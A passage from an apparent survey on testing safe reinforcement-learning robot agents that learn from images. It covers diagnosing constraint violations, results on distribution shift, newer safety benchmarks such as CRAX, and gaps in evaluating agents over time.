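| Missed violation | Run the cost model on the latent state computed from the real images during the violation | The predicted probability is low, although the probe finds the hazard |
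| Wrong dynamics | Start the world model several steps earlier and give it the actions that the robot took | The predicted path misses the hazard |
| Badly tuned multiplier | Compare predicted with measured costs, and plot the multiplier over training | The predictions are accurate, but the multiplier was still rising or swinging when training ended |

The check for a missed violation uses the latent state computed from the real images, so that errors in the dynamics model can't affect the result. If the cost model identifies the violation from this state but didn't predict it in advance, the dynamics model is the likely cause.

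If the model did predict the violation, the policy may have taken the action anyway because it led to more reward. A budget on expected cost allows this, so it is a failure only if the average cost is too high. If the Lagrange multiplier rises throughout training, its step size is probably too small, and if it swings widely, the step size is probably too large. If the multiplier has settled and the real cost is still above budget, the cost estimate used to update it is probably too low.

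A failure can have several causes at once. In a simulator, the tester can separate them by replacing one learned part with the true one and retraining. Tayal and Nambi did this with ShieldVLA on a task in which a simulated car steers past obstacles. ShieldVLA learns its safety margin from another model's judgements of the images, and they replaced those judgements with the true distance to the obstacle. The average cost fell only from 1.30 to 1.13, and safe success rose from 32% to 38%. Errors in the safety labels therefore explain few of the failures on this task.

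When changed conditions are the cause, the next step is to change one condition at a time. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates changes in the starting state, the dynamics and the way the camera shows the scene. On simulated robot-hand tasks, the method PIE-G coped fairly well with new colours and moving backgrounds but lost much more performance when the camera moved. Another method, SGQN, handled stronger changes in how the camera shows the scene better than stronger changes in the starting state or the dynamics. These results concern task performance, not safety, but they show why a single robustness score is little help in finding a fault.

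### What benchmarks test now

Newer benchmarks cover a much wider range of settings than Safety Gym's three robots and three tasks. HASARD tests whether agents that observe through images behave safely in a first-person game, IS-Bench tests safety during household tasks, and HABIT places driving agents among pedestrians who react to them. CRAX is more like Safety Gym than these are, but has eight tasks and eight robot bodies, and provides images from a camera on the robot or outside it.

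CRAX also runs much faster because it simulates thousands of robots in parallel on a graphics processor. Without camera images, it reaches about a million steps per second on its basic navigation task. At that speed, 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps take about three seconds, so computing time is no longer a good reason to test an agent for only ten episodes in a simulator like this.

Learning from images remains difficult there. On five of the eight tasks, none of the four algorithms that Tomilin and colleagues tested learned a meaningful policy from 64 × 64 images, even at the lowest difficulty and even without a constraint. On the other three, images lowered the reward and made the budget harder to meet. All four algorithms were model-free, so the results don't show how well an agent with a world model would do. CRAX also uses the usual budget of 25 and measures safety only by average cost.

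In their October 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues sort evaluations by whether they test the model's predictions, the choice of plan, the robot's behaviour or its operation over time. They find that studies rarely connect these levels. A paper may report prediction errors without showing which ones changed a plan, or count collisions without recording what the model predicted beforehand.

To connect predictions with plans, Wang and colleagues propose running the same candidate plans in the learned model and in an independent simulator. The tester would then count the dangerous plans that the model ranks near the top and the safe ones that it rejects. The tester would also need to check separately whether the planner proposes any safe plans, since accurate ranking can't help if every candidate is dangerous. This is a recommendation, and no study they examined has established it as a standard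 method.

One review identifies repeated updates as the largest gap in testing over time, and most of the studies it examined test only one version of an agent. A new encoder can invalidate a filter's calibration, and a new cost model can change which plan ranks first, so a robot that has passed its test may need another after retraining.
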